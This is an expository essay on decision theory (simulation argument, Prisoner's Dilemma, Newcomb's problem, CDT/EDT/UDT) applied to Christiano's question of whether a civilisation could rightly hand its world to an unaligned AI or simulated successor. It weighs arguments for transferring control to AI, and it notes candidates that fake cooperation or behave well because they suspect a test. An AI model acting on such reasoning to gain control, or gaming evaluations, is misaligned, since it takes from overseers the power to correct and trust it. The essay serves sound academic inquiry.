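# Cooperation by agents who may be simulated, and the incentive to reward cooperative successors

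## The decision and the ideas behind it

One of the stranger problems in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, concerns an agent that must decide who succeeds it without knowing whether its own world is a simulation. In one example, a civilisation is about to build a technology powerful enough to settle its future (advanced artificial intelligence, in the discussion the example comes from), and it puts the risk of extinction at 10%. The civilisation has also simulated a planet for long enough that intelligent life evolved there and formed a society. It could instead show those people the outside world and give them control of it. They would think much faster than their makers and have less to fear from ecological disaster, so the world might well be safer in their hands, but their makers would lose control of it.

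A *successor* is an agent or civilisation that takes over control and resources from the one before it. The simulated society is a *candidate* to become a successor, and a *handover* means giving it control of one's own world. An *outside* civilisation lives in the unsimulated world and runs the evaluation, while an *inside* civilisation lives in a simulation that someone is evaluating.

If the civilisation knew it was not in a simulation, the choice would depend largely on how much it cared about strangers. But it cannot rule out that an older civilisation evolved it in a computer for the same purpose, and is waiting to see what it does with its own candidates before deciding whether to let it out. In that case refusing to hand over protects very little, and handing over may be how it gets out. There may also be many other civilisations, permanently out of contact, that face the same choice.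 If all of them handed over, they would in effect exchange worlds, and none would have to run the 10% risk.

### Inside or outside

The main reason to take the inside possibility seriously is the simulation argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumed that a computer would be conscious if it replicated the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind with less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to build such machines, f_I the fraction of the survivors that want to simulate people like their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations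 is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred survives, one survivor in a hundred is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs a million, the product is 100 and f_sim, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated, is 100/101, or about 99%. Since each interested civilisation could run an enormous number of simulations, Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true, though the formula doesn't show which: almost no civilisation survives long enough to run such simulations, almost no survivor runs them, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in one.

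Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from a fraction to a degree of belief. Someone who knows that a fraction x of people live in simulations, and has no evidence about which group they are in, should believe with probability x that they live in one. He compares this to a harmless stretch of DNA carried by a fraction x of the population. Each person who hasn't been tested should put their own chance of carrying it at x. *Self-locating uncertainty* is uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable positions in the world is one's own.

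A civilisation that already simulates societies will find it harder than we do to believe that almost no civilisation gains that ability or uses it. But Bostrom's formula does not apply to it unchanged. His simulators study their forebears, whereas these evaluators want a successor, and the number of candidates they create depends on how many civilisations have decided that handing over to a successor is a good idea. The civilisation's chance of being simulated therefore depends partly on what others like it decide, and its own decision may be some evidence about that.

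### The Prisoner's Dilemma and superrationality

The obstacle to a shuffle of worlds is that each civilisation would do better still by receiving a world and keeping its own. The usual model for this kind of difficulty is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood discovered at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, retells it as a secret trade. Two strangers agree to leave full bags for each other at separate places in a forest, and they will never deal with each other again. Each can cooperate by leaving a full bag or defect by leaving an empty one. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the row player's payoff first, the game looks like this:

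| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so defecting *dominates* cooperating. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Hofstadter gives two conditions for a game of this type. First, the payoffs must rank T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the payoff of a lone cooperator. Second, (T + S)/2 must be less than R, so that players who meet repeatedly cannot gain by taking turns to exploit each other. Both conditions hold here, since 4 > 3 > 1 > 0 and the average of 4 and 0 is 2, which is less than 3.

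Handover roughly fits the pattern. A civilisation does best if it keeps its world and receives another (4), and worst if it gives its world away and receives nothing (0). If all hand over, each swaps one world for another and avoids a 10% risk of extinction (3). If none does, each keeps its own world and takes that risk (1). Only the order of the payoffs carries over, because the two middle outcomes differ only by that risk and so are much closer in value than 3 and 1.

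Players who meet repeatedly can enforce cooperation by retaliating. Tit for Tat, the program that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. A civilisation gives its world away only once, so it cannot rely on retaliation.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, proposed a different reason to cooperate in the one-shot game. Suppose that all the players reason well, know this about each other, and face the same problem with the same information. If the problem has a rational answer, each will reach it, just as two schoolchildren will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player is better off if everyone cooperates. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they reason this way, count on the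 others to do so, and count on the others to count on it too. Choosing at random would not improve on this, because if both players cooperate with probability p, each can expect 1 + 2p points in the game above, which is highest when p is 1.

Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each person made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. If everyone had cooperated, each would have received $57. Instead, fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Axelrod defected and had no qualms about it. One cooperator had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning before abandoning it. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted that a third of the group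 would cooperate. He then stopped using his own thinking as a model of the other players' and calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting.

The experiment suggests that few players accept the argument, but it does not refute it, because the argument concerns players who all accept it. Even a little doubt about whether the others accept it can make cooperation fail. In a game that Hofstadter credits to the mathematician Bob Wolf, each of twenty people can press a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000; if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is the better bet only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others refrain, which requires a chance of about 89% for each of them if they decide independently. A player who wavers slightly will infer that the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more.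 Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt, and it means that the resemblance between players that was supposed to support cooperation can also undermine it.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Buresh's last step raises the general question of whether an agent should treat its own choice as information about things the choice does not cause. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. In the version in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), the predictor has since moved on to its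 next game, and nothing can change what the box contains.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The agent's choice has no effect on p, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars, taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, and a follower of CDT takes both. Such an agent also defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If the copy cooperates with probability q, then cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1, which is one point more for any q. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich discusses a similar case with "psychological twins" and calls cooperation there "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign of what the twin will do but has no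 influence on it.

According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, including what the act indicates about things it does not cause. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box is worth an expected 1,000,000r dollars and taking both is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. One box is therefore better when r exceeds 50.05%. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, one box is worth $800,000 and both are worth $201,000. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can only get 3 for both by cooperating or 1 for both by defecting, so a follower of EDT cooperates. The same reasoning can apply to an inexact copy. If the two choices match with probability r, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3r and defecting has one of 4 − 3r, so cooperating is better when r exceeds two thirds.

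One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, and that the two-boxer made the best of a worse situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry partly agrees with the one-boxers. It says that someone who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, though actually taking one box is still irrational. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a theory can comfortably separate the disposition from the act.

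EDT also has a problem case. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gives some protection. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't, and among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. But most chewers carry the gene, so deciding to chew is evidence of having it, and a follower of EDT apparently has to abstain from something that would help. Some defenders reply that the agent can already feel its urge to chew and learns nothing more from chewing. But Yudkowsky notes that those who make this reply think it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He separates the two cases by asking what a follower of CDT would want to commit to in advance. Before the prediction, such an agent would want to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause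 the predictor to fill that box, but it would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) makes that advance standpoint the basis of every choice. An agent that follows it chooses the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. The idea goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, who asked how a program that knows its own source code should pick an output for a given input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the procedure. Before looking at any input, the agent scores every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs:

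EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible courses of events E, where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f and U(E) is how good E would be. The agent finds the mapping with the highest score, and when an input arrives it returns the output that mapping assigns. In Newcomb's problem, the policy of taking one box scores higher if the predictor is reliable. When the agent plays against an exact copy of itself, both run the same policy, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

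So far UDT and EDT agree. They differ when the agent learns something before it acts, as in a case known as counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $100, so followers of both CDT and EDT refuse. The overview *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. A follower of UDT would pay. Many people find it hard to accept that a rational agent should give up money it knows it will never get back, and it is not settled how much of its knowledge the agent should set aside when it ranks policies. Under UDT, the civilisation would choose a single policy for every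 position it might occupy, and might have to go through with a handover even after learning for certain that it was not in a simulation.

### What "acausal" means

*Acausal cooperation* is cooperation between agents that cannot affect or contact each other, based on each reasoning about how the other chooses. It involves no telepathy or influence backwards in time, though the name can suggest either. Hofstadter illustrates this with a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. Someone about to seal an envelope with the answer 49 checks her arithmetic and changes it to 39. She now expects the other envelopes to contain 39 as well, but she has not affected their contents. Similarly, a player who reconsiders and decides to cooperate can come to expect cooperation from the others without influencing them. A follower of CDT can accept all of this and still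 deny that the new expectation is a reason to choose one act over another.

The handover case is partly causal. If the civilisation is inside a simulation, its evaluator is watching, and the way it treats its candidates causally affects the evaluator's decision, so even a follower of CDT has to take that into account. Acausal reasoning matters most to a civilisation outside a simulation, where nobody is watching and a handover is at most evidence of what similar civilisations do elsewhere.

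### What the civilisation has to settle

Before it can act, the civilisation needs a rule for choosing successors. If the rule favours candidates that would also follow it, the rule has to refer to itself without being circular. The civilisation then has to work out whether it would benefit from following the rule, given the chance that it is in a simulation. To apply the rule, it has to predict a candidate that is making predictions about candidates of its own. It also has to distinguish a candidate that would really hand over from one that behaves well because it suspects a test.

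Other parties complicate the decision. Someone outside might promise rewards to successors that spare the civilisations they replace, and the civilisation would have to judge how much weight to give that promise. Different simulators might reward opposite conduct. Any rule for allocating worlds also determines which kinds of agent become numerous, and these may not be the kinds its author intended. The civilisation may also exist only because someone selected for agents that hand over. If so, it has to decide whether that gives it any reason, now that it exists, to do what its selector wanted.

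## Writing the rule: hand over only to successors that would do the same

The simulated planet example comes from Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In a 2018 essay, he considered whether people could ever be right to hand the future to an unaligned AI. He thought that some unaligned AIs would probably make acceptable successors, and that one way to find them is to ask what they would do in our place. His readers soon noticed that this test was too easy to pass.

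### What counts as a good successor

Christiano calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. A competent aligned AI easily qualifies, because people who give it control haven't really given anything up. The definition matters for systems with aims of their own. The people of the simulated planet count as such a system, since they run on a computer and nobody designed them to do what we want.

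Both numbers in the gamble are open to argument. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written at the 2023 AI Safety Camp research programme, points out that Christiano gives little support for the 10%. The figure matters because a civilisation that expects to destroy itself half the time should accept any successor worth more than 0.5. One reader argued that some outcomes are worse than extinction. If valuable alien life could arise in the part of the universe we can reach, an expansionist AI with no moral value would be worse than a nuclear war, because it would take the aliens' space as well as ours. If that AI scores 0, extinction scores somewhat more than 0, which slightly raises the bar for a good successor.

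The definition concerns what a successor would do with the universe. A conscious AI might deserve kindness and still be a terrible choice to put in charge. Christiano fears that compassionate people will confuse whether an AI deserves kindness with whether it should be in charge, especially once developers can build AI systems optimised to seem sympathetic. He thinks corporations are as good a comparison for our AI descendants as children, which people tend to picture when they expect to be happy with whatever those descendants choose. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and maximising some strange analogue of profit. When a reader suggested studying consciousness first, he replied that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. If its goals aren't worth achieving, we shouldn't expect much value as a by-product, because nobody will be aiming for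 it.

Another reader objected that a good successor is just an aligned AI, because if we would be glad to see it take over, its values must match ours at some level. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. By that definition, an AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is aligned, but a simulated civilisation that has never heard of us is not, however much we would admire what it does.

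### From the golden rule to a test

Christiano's first argument for accepting some unaligned successors is the golden rule, which he finds compelling even when nobody can return the favour. He wants to relieve suffering in extreme poverty and in factory farms largely because he would want the same if the positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens and would hesitate to let the people of Earth ruin the people of Alpha Centauri. An unaligned AI might be in roughly the same position as an alien. We hold all the power over it because we got here first. If we use that power to rule out every unaligned successor, we may end up extinct, or with an AI that no one is happy with.

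This argument is strongest if the candidate comes from the same distribution of possible civilisations as we do, so that we could as easily have been in its place. That helps to explain why the thought experiment uses evolution to produce the candidate. Christiano has a weak intuition that small departures wouldn't matter much morally. For example, the simulators might make the planets 10% smaller than real ones, tilt some chance events in life's favour, or run a smaller population for more generations.

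His second argument is the exchange of worlds, which goes wrong when only some civilisations take part. Suppose that 100 civilisations hold one world each. Sixty are *nice*, meaning they would give a simulated civilisation control rather than risk extinction, and the other forty are *mean*. Each nice civilisation hands its world to a candidate picked at random from the same mix, so about 36 of the 60 worlds go to nice candidates and 24 to mean ones. The mean civilisations also keep their original 40, so the mean kinds end up with about 64 worlds and the nice kinds with 36. Christiano says this transfer would be acceptable on some moral views but not on many others.

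His remedy is to test candidates before releasing them. The civilisation is already simulating them, so it can check whether they would hand control to a simulated civilisation of their own, and release only those that would. Nice civilisations then keep all 60 worlds among themselves, while mean ones keep their 40 and accept the risks. A civilisation that might itself be a simulated candidate also has a purely causal reason to behave well.

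Simulating a civilisation nearly as large as one's own, with computers nearly as large, would take a great deal of computing power. Christiano thinks a simulator could often avoid this by running many individuals or small groups through the decisions that matter and guessing the test's result earlier. Someone simulating humans might predict the behaviour of the modern world without ever running a population above 100,000. If one civilisation in ten accepts the bargain, the simulator needs ten attempts on average, and so ten times the computing power. To be 95% sure of finding at least one acceptable candidate, it would need to set aside enough for 29 attempts. Apart from this, Christiano thinks the calculation doesn't depend much on how many civilisations accept.

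That estimate covers only computation, but the testing also raises a moral problem. Candidates with human-level intelligence can presumably suffer, as *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* observes, and they may create further simulated populations that can suffer as well. On the one-in-ten figure, the simulator makes nine civilisations that it will not release for every one it releases. A civilisation that took the golden rule seriously would owe those nine something, and providing for them could take more resources than the testing.

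### Why unconditional cooperators have to fail

As first stated, the test requires only that a candidate would hand over. An *unconditional cooperator*, an agent that hands over to any candidate, passes it. One reader called this agent CooperateBot and argued that giving it a world is as bad as giving the world to a random civilisation, since CooperateBot would then hand the world to one. With the mix above, 40% of the worlds given to unconditional cooperators would go to mean civilisations at the next handover, so the test would only delay those transfers by one step.

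Releasing every candidate that hands over would also discourage candidates from testing their successors. Testing needs more simulations, perhaps ten times as many as taking the first civilisation that comes along. If evaluators would release a candidate whether or not it had tested, it does best by skipping the tests.

The reader's solution was to favour civilisations that check whether their own candidates are nice, but one extra check is not enough. A *refuser* is an agent that accepts control when offered it but never hands over. A level 0 agent hands over to anyone, a level 1 agent rejects only refusers, a level 2 agent accepts only level 1 and above, and so on. A level 5 agent can pass its world to a level 4 agent, which can pass it to a level 3 agent, and after a few more steps it reaches a level 0 agent, which will give it to anyone, including a refuser. Adding more levels of checking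 delays this outcome but does not prevent it.

To stop it, the rule has to refer to itself. A *conditional cooperator* is an agent that hands over only to candidates that would apply the same condition. An agent that always refuses satisfies this trivially, because it never hands over to the wrong candidate. The full rule therefore requires the agent both to hand over to candidates that follow the rule and to turn away those that don't.

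### A rule that mentions itself

A reply in the discussion named the rule "scheme X". Under it, a civilisation lets its simulated people out with a probability equal to its estimate of the chance that a civilisation of them would run scheme X. Another participant objected that this definition contains X itself, so it doesn't reduce to an ordinary statement about what some agent does. The first participant answered that we can recognise X without a formal definition, by looking in on a civilisation as it builds its successor and seeing whether it is doing the same thing we are. The objector thought the recursion could be formalised with some machinery, and worried more about whether we could predict an alien society at all.

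The recursion also allows more than one answer. Imagine four civilisations, A, B, C and D. A and B hand over only to each other, and so do C and D. All four can truthfully say that they "hand over only to those that would do the same". Yet A and C turn each other away, because each takes "the same" to mean its own pair's rule. A civilisation that wants to belong to a large group has to guess how others will read the rule, which favours the simplest and least parochial reading it can find.

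It helps if the rule tolerates small differences. The reply that introduced scheme X allowed for candidates that devised a very similar scheme Y, which would probably be fine, or a cleverer idea, which the civilisation could judge when it saw it. If A and C accepted near matches, the two pairs might merge. But an agent that accepts near matches of near matches moves back towards level 0, so the tolerance should cover only versions that would keep out both unconditional cooperators and refusers.

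Scheme X also makes release probabilistic. Suppose that half the candidates each have a 90% chance of being conditional cooperators and the other half a 10% chance. If the civilisation releases each candidate with a probability equal to that chance, it releases half of them, and 82% of those released are conditional cooperators. If it instead released only the better group, it would release the same number, and 90% would be conditional cooperators. But matching the probability gives every candidate some reason to become a little more cooperative, whereas a strict cut-off gives no such reason to candidates too far below it to have any hope of passing.

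### Following control from one civilisation to the next

The reader who raised the problem of CooperateBot also suggested comparing rules by modelling possible civilisations as a network. Each civilisation is a node, and each link has the probability that one civilisation passes control to another. Some links lead to "sink" states where control stops moving, because the civilisation has died out, built an aligned AI or avoided disaster in some other way. This is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state, and it resembles PageRank, the method that ranks web pages by the links between them. The aim is to choose the policy for passing control that makes ending in a good sink most likely.

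A small example shows how much the choice of successor can matter. Suppose that a civilisation succeeds alone with probability s. Otherwise it sees failure coming and hands over, and the successor it picks is a conditional cooperator with probability a. Any other choice counts as a loss. Let G be the chance that a world in the hands of a conditional cooperator comes to a good end. The successor faces the same situation and follows the same rule, so G appears on both sides:

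G = s + (1 − s) × a × G, which gives G = s / (1 − (1 − s)a)

With s = 0.5 and a = 0.95, G is 0.5/0.525, or about 0.95. An unconditional cooperator that picks at random from a pool with 10% conditional cooperators gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.55. A civilisation that never hands over gets 0.5. The table gives the chance of a good end for other values of s, keeping a = 0.95 and the same 10% pool.

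| Chance of success alone (s) | Never hands over | Hands over to anyone | Conditional, a = 0.8 | Conditional, a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The civilisations in most danger gain the most from careful selection, and handing over at random does little good in any row. But a value of 0.95 for a is hard to reach. If conditional cooperators are 10% of the pool, even a test that never rejects one of them has to reject more than 99.4% of everyone else to reach 0.95.

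Two assumptions make the rule look better than it is. The first is that each new civilisation has an independent chance of success. If half of all worlds face a danger that no civilisation can survive and the rest face none, s is still 0.5, but handing over changes nothing and G is also 0.5. The second is that a civilisation sees failure coming in time to hand over, and so gives up nothing by doing it. But Christiano's civilisation has to decide while it still has a 90% chance of success. With a = 0.95, handing over at that point improves the odds only if the successor would succeed more than about 94.7% of the time. The simulated people's advantages might give them such odds. But a successor also has to try to solve the problem itself. If every conditional cooperator handed over immediately, control would pass from one to the next until somebody chose badly, and G would be zero.

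Counting any other successor as a loss is harsh, though, because a refuser might also avoid disaster half the time. If its success were worth as much as anyone's, a conditional cooperator would get about 0.98 and an unconditional cooperator about 0.77, so the gap between them would shrink from 0.40 to 0.20. The case for the niceness test therefore depends partly on how much a civilisation minds leaving its world to a refuser.

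The same reader proposed a practical strategy, named after CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with members of a recognisable group. The civilisation looks for a set of civilisations with three properties: enough of them have some chance of solving the problem themselves, those that cannot solve it mostly hand control to others in the set, and an outsider can tell who belongs without a detailed simulation. The first property prevents control from being handed on forever. The third makes the strategy workable, but any easily checked sign of membership will exclude some civilisations that would have made good successors. The reader doubted that this was the best available strategy.

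### Good in themselves or good in exchange

So far the standard for a successor has been almost entirely about conduct, so a candidate that passes the test might still fill its new world with things we consider worthless. One participant in the discussion therefore divided good successors into two groups. *Directly good* successors use our part of the universe in ways that are good by our own values. *Indirectly good* successors may not, but our choosing them is correlated with other civilisations elsewhere choosing successors like us. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and knows it is outside a simulation has no reason to want an indirectly good successor, because its choice has no effect elsewhere.

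Christiano was weakly inclined to put more weight on indirectly good successors, though he thought the distinction blurred. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) has to decide how much of its knowledge to ignore. If it ignores even which values it has, it will favour a policy that serves many sets of values, and a successor that satisfies some of the others starts to look directly good. It could instead take its values as given and treat its choice as acausal influence on agents with different ones. Christiano suspected that the difference between these descriptions might be only semantic.

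The same overlap creates a risk of counting niceness twice. A participant asked whether the golden rule belonged among Christiano's values, which go into a decision theory, or among the policies that come out of it. Someone who cares about aliens directly and also follows UDT might be too nice, or too certain that niceness is right. Suppose a civilisation's moral intuition is that a handover is worth 0.6, on a scale where an aligned AI is worth 1. It writes 0.6 into its values, works out that handing over goes with an expected return of 0.4 from other civilisations, and arrives at 1.0, above the bar of 0.9. But the intuition may already have been a rough sense of that return. The 0.6 would then include the 0.4, and the successor would fall well short of the bar.

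Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition that comes before any clear separation between values and decision theory. If decision theory explained the intuition, it would be weaker evidence about values, and vice versa. He added that he might endorse some forms of double counting. This is a reasonable account of where the intuition comes from, but it gives a civilisation no method for dividing the 0.6, and the decision can depend on that division.

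Another reader suggested judging a successor by whether we can imagine wanting what it wants if only inessential facts about ourselves changed, rather than by whether we want it now. It is hard to say which facts are essential. They might include little more than a willingness to take part in the exchange of worlds, in which case the niceness test would be the whole moral standard, or they might include a long set of virtues. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* similarly objects that the word "nice" is vague and bound to human experience. The word is less vague as a test of conduct, because a candidate either would hand over on the right condition or would not, but it leaves nearly everything open as a description of a civilisation whose future we would be glad about.

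We also can't assume that an intelligent successor will care about others. In a parable from *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, someone asks whether all sentient life must naturally respect the wants of other sentient life, and the alien drones answer, "that's a you thing". If the drones are right, a candidate can be clever, conscious and honest about its rule for handing over, and still not care about anyone outside the bargain.

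### Whether being replaced is a loss

Christiano considers, but doubts, the objection that people might prefer to go on living in their own universe, which would make the shuffle a moral catastrophe. The answer depends partly on who benefits. An outside civilisation that hands over stays where it is, and its cooperation benefits a similar civilisation that someone lets out of a simulation elsewhere. It loses very little if it wants beings with its values to flourish somewhere, but if its members want to run their own affairs, they have given something up for the benefit of strangers.

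The loss is smaller if the handover doesn't cover everything. Christiano was thinking mainly about the other stars and galaxies, and set aside what happens to people on Earth. A civilisation could in principle keep its home and hand over the rest, but this would work only if the successor, which would control everything else, honoured the arrangement.

Some of his readers disputed whether replacement is bad at all. One said that they could be happy even with an AI that turned the universe into paperclips, since humanity would have left a permanent mark, and that our descendants in a million years won't share our values anyway. Another answered that a mark means nothing if nobody is left to see it. The second reader also thought that our descendants would probably still want love, truth and beauty, but would pursue them in ways we couldn't recognise, just as a cave-dweller might at first mistake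 living in a house for homelessness. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* draws a similar line. Its author wants human values to mature and our children to have goals that would astonish us, but fears a "valueless wasteland". On this view, a civilisation can be replaced by a strange successor and lose little, but it loses nearly everything if the successor's goals have no value, so those goals matter more than the successor's ancestry.

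### Handing over now or keeping the choice open

Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one. An aligned AI lets people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible, such as handing over control, and they can still hand over later if that turns out to be right. He treats the good successor as a plausible plan B in case alignment proves too hard. Forced to guess, he said that unaligned successors flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, and that more thought could move that figure to 0% or above 90%.

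More recent writers have been more willing to hand over, for other reasons. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral argument. Such systems could be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster, and the author expects that a future under human control would miss most of the value it could have had. The handover would happen only after strong evidence that the systems were not scheming, had stable preferences that changed only for good reasons, were good at philosophy and did not want to lock in their current values. They would also need to be far more intelligent than people and have a record of good decisions in smaller matters.

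Bentham's Bulldog responds to the complaint that this disenfranchises humans by arguing that a future without a handover might disenfranchise far more beings, because digital minds could vastly outnumber us and have no political rights. People could also keep the resources near Earth while AI systems directed the use of distant space. The proposal shares Christiano's concern for alignment, but it selects for morally reflective AI, which has to be willing to drop any rule it finds a good argument against, including the one rule that a conditional cooperator has to keep. Such an AI may well adopt conditional cooperation if the argument for it is sound, but none of the proposal's listed conditions checks that it does.

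Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) comes closer to Christiano's reasoning. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more very powerful beings or civilisations whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might include simulators. If the host has norms, he argues, we have both moral and prudential reasons to respect them, and so to build a superintelligence that will be a good cosmic citizen. He compares us to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who have all asked to keep the window open. Even a traveller strong enough to get their own way may have a moral reason to go along with the others. Nor is it up to us alone to decide how much weight each civilisation's wishes should get, whether by one vote per civilisation or one vote per joule of energy.

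This gives conditional cooperators a possible way to agree on what their rule means, since they could all try to follow the norm that most of the host would endorse. But they would have to infer that norm without hearing from anyone, and Bostrom allows that the host might be divided or at war. Without independent evidence about other civilisations, each cooperator may attribute its own idea of fairness to the host. The pairs in the earlier example would then still disagree, with both members convinced that they were following the cosmic rule.

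Bostrom also raises a problem with waiting. Some prudential reasons for behaving well depend on not knowing one's position, and a later, better-informed civilisation may know its position. If it learned that it was outside every simulation and had nothing to gain from cooperating, it might keep everything for itself, using the options we had preserved for it. A civilisation that wants both to wait and to cooperate would therefore have to pass on the disposition to cooperate along with the choice, so it would have to settle at least part of the question now.

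## Working out whether the rule pays for an agent that may be simulated

Whether the hope of release justifies following the rule depends on how likely the civilisation is to be in a simulation, which depends on how many others follow the rule.

### The causal case

Let p be the civilisation's credence that it is inside, and let V be what release would be worth to it. Its chance of release is a if it cooperates and f if it doesn't. If it is outside, cooperating costs it c. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) then cooperates when

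p(a − f)V > (1 − p)c

The left side is what the agent expects to gain if someone is testing it, and the right side is what it expects to lose if nobody is. Let V be 1 on the earlier scale, where an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0. A fairly good test might release 90% of the candidates that cooperate and 10% of those that don't, so a − f is 0.8. An outside civilisation can expect 0.9 by acting alone, and if it values the candidate's future at 0.85, it loses 0.05 by handing over. The agent should then cooperate if p exceeds 0.05/(0.8 + 0.05), or about 6%.

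How high p must be depends on c. If the civilisation thinks the candidate's future is worthless, c is 0.9 and p has to exceed 53%. If it values that future at more than 0.9, the candidate is already a good successor, and the civilisation has reason to hand over even if simulations are ignored. The causal argument matters most for candidates whose future it values at slightly less than 0.9.

The choice also has to affect the chance of release. An evaluator could pick candidates by something that correlates with cooperating, such as their early history, rather than by their decisions. Cooperators would still be released more often, but no candidate could improve its chances by cooperating, so a follower of CDT would refuse to cooperate. The gap between a and f also narrows if candidates can fake cooperation.

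### How adoption changes the odds

Bostrom's simulators could run any number of simulations, but evaluators looking for a successor stop when they find one, which makes p easier to work out. Suppose that a share x of outside civilisations adopt the rule, that their test makes no mistakes, and that candidates come from the same distribution as outsiders, so that a share x of candidates would pass. Each adopter then runs 1/x simulations on average. If 10% of 1,000 outsiders adopt the rule, those 100 run an average of ten simulations each, which makes 1,000 insiders. If half adopt it, those 500 run an average of two each, which again makes 1,000 insiders. There is one insider per outsider for any x above zero, so p is 1/2.

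The cost of cooperating does depend on x. If each simulation costs 0.01, an adopter's expected cost of finding a successor is 0.01/x. With p at 1/2 and an error-free test, the inequality reduces to V > c, so if the value of release, V, is 1, the rule is worthwhile only if x exceeds 1%. Adding the earlier loss of 0.05 from the handover raises the threshold only to 1.05%.

A test that makes mistakes also changes p. If it passes 10% of the candidates that would not cooperate, many searches end early with the wrong successor, so there are fewer insiders per outsider. Dividing both sides of the inequality by 1 − p makes the two tests easy to compare. The gain is then the odds of being inside times (a − f)V, and the loss is c, which here includes only the simulations.

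| Share adopting (x) | p, error-free test | Gain | Cost | p, 90%/10% test | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With the weaker test, the rule becomes worthwhile at 1.25%. Running more simulations raises the total cost and the number of insiders in the same proportion, so the threshold is the cost of one simulation divided by (a − f)V.

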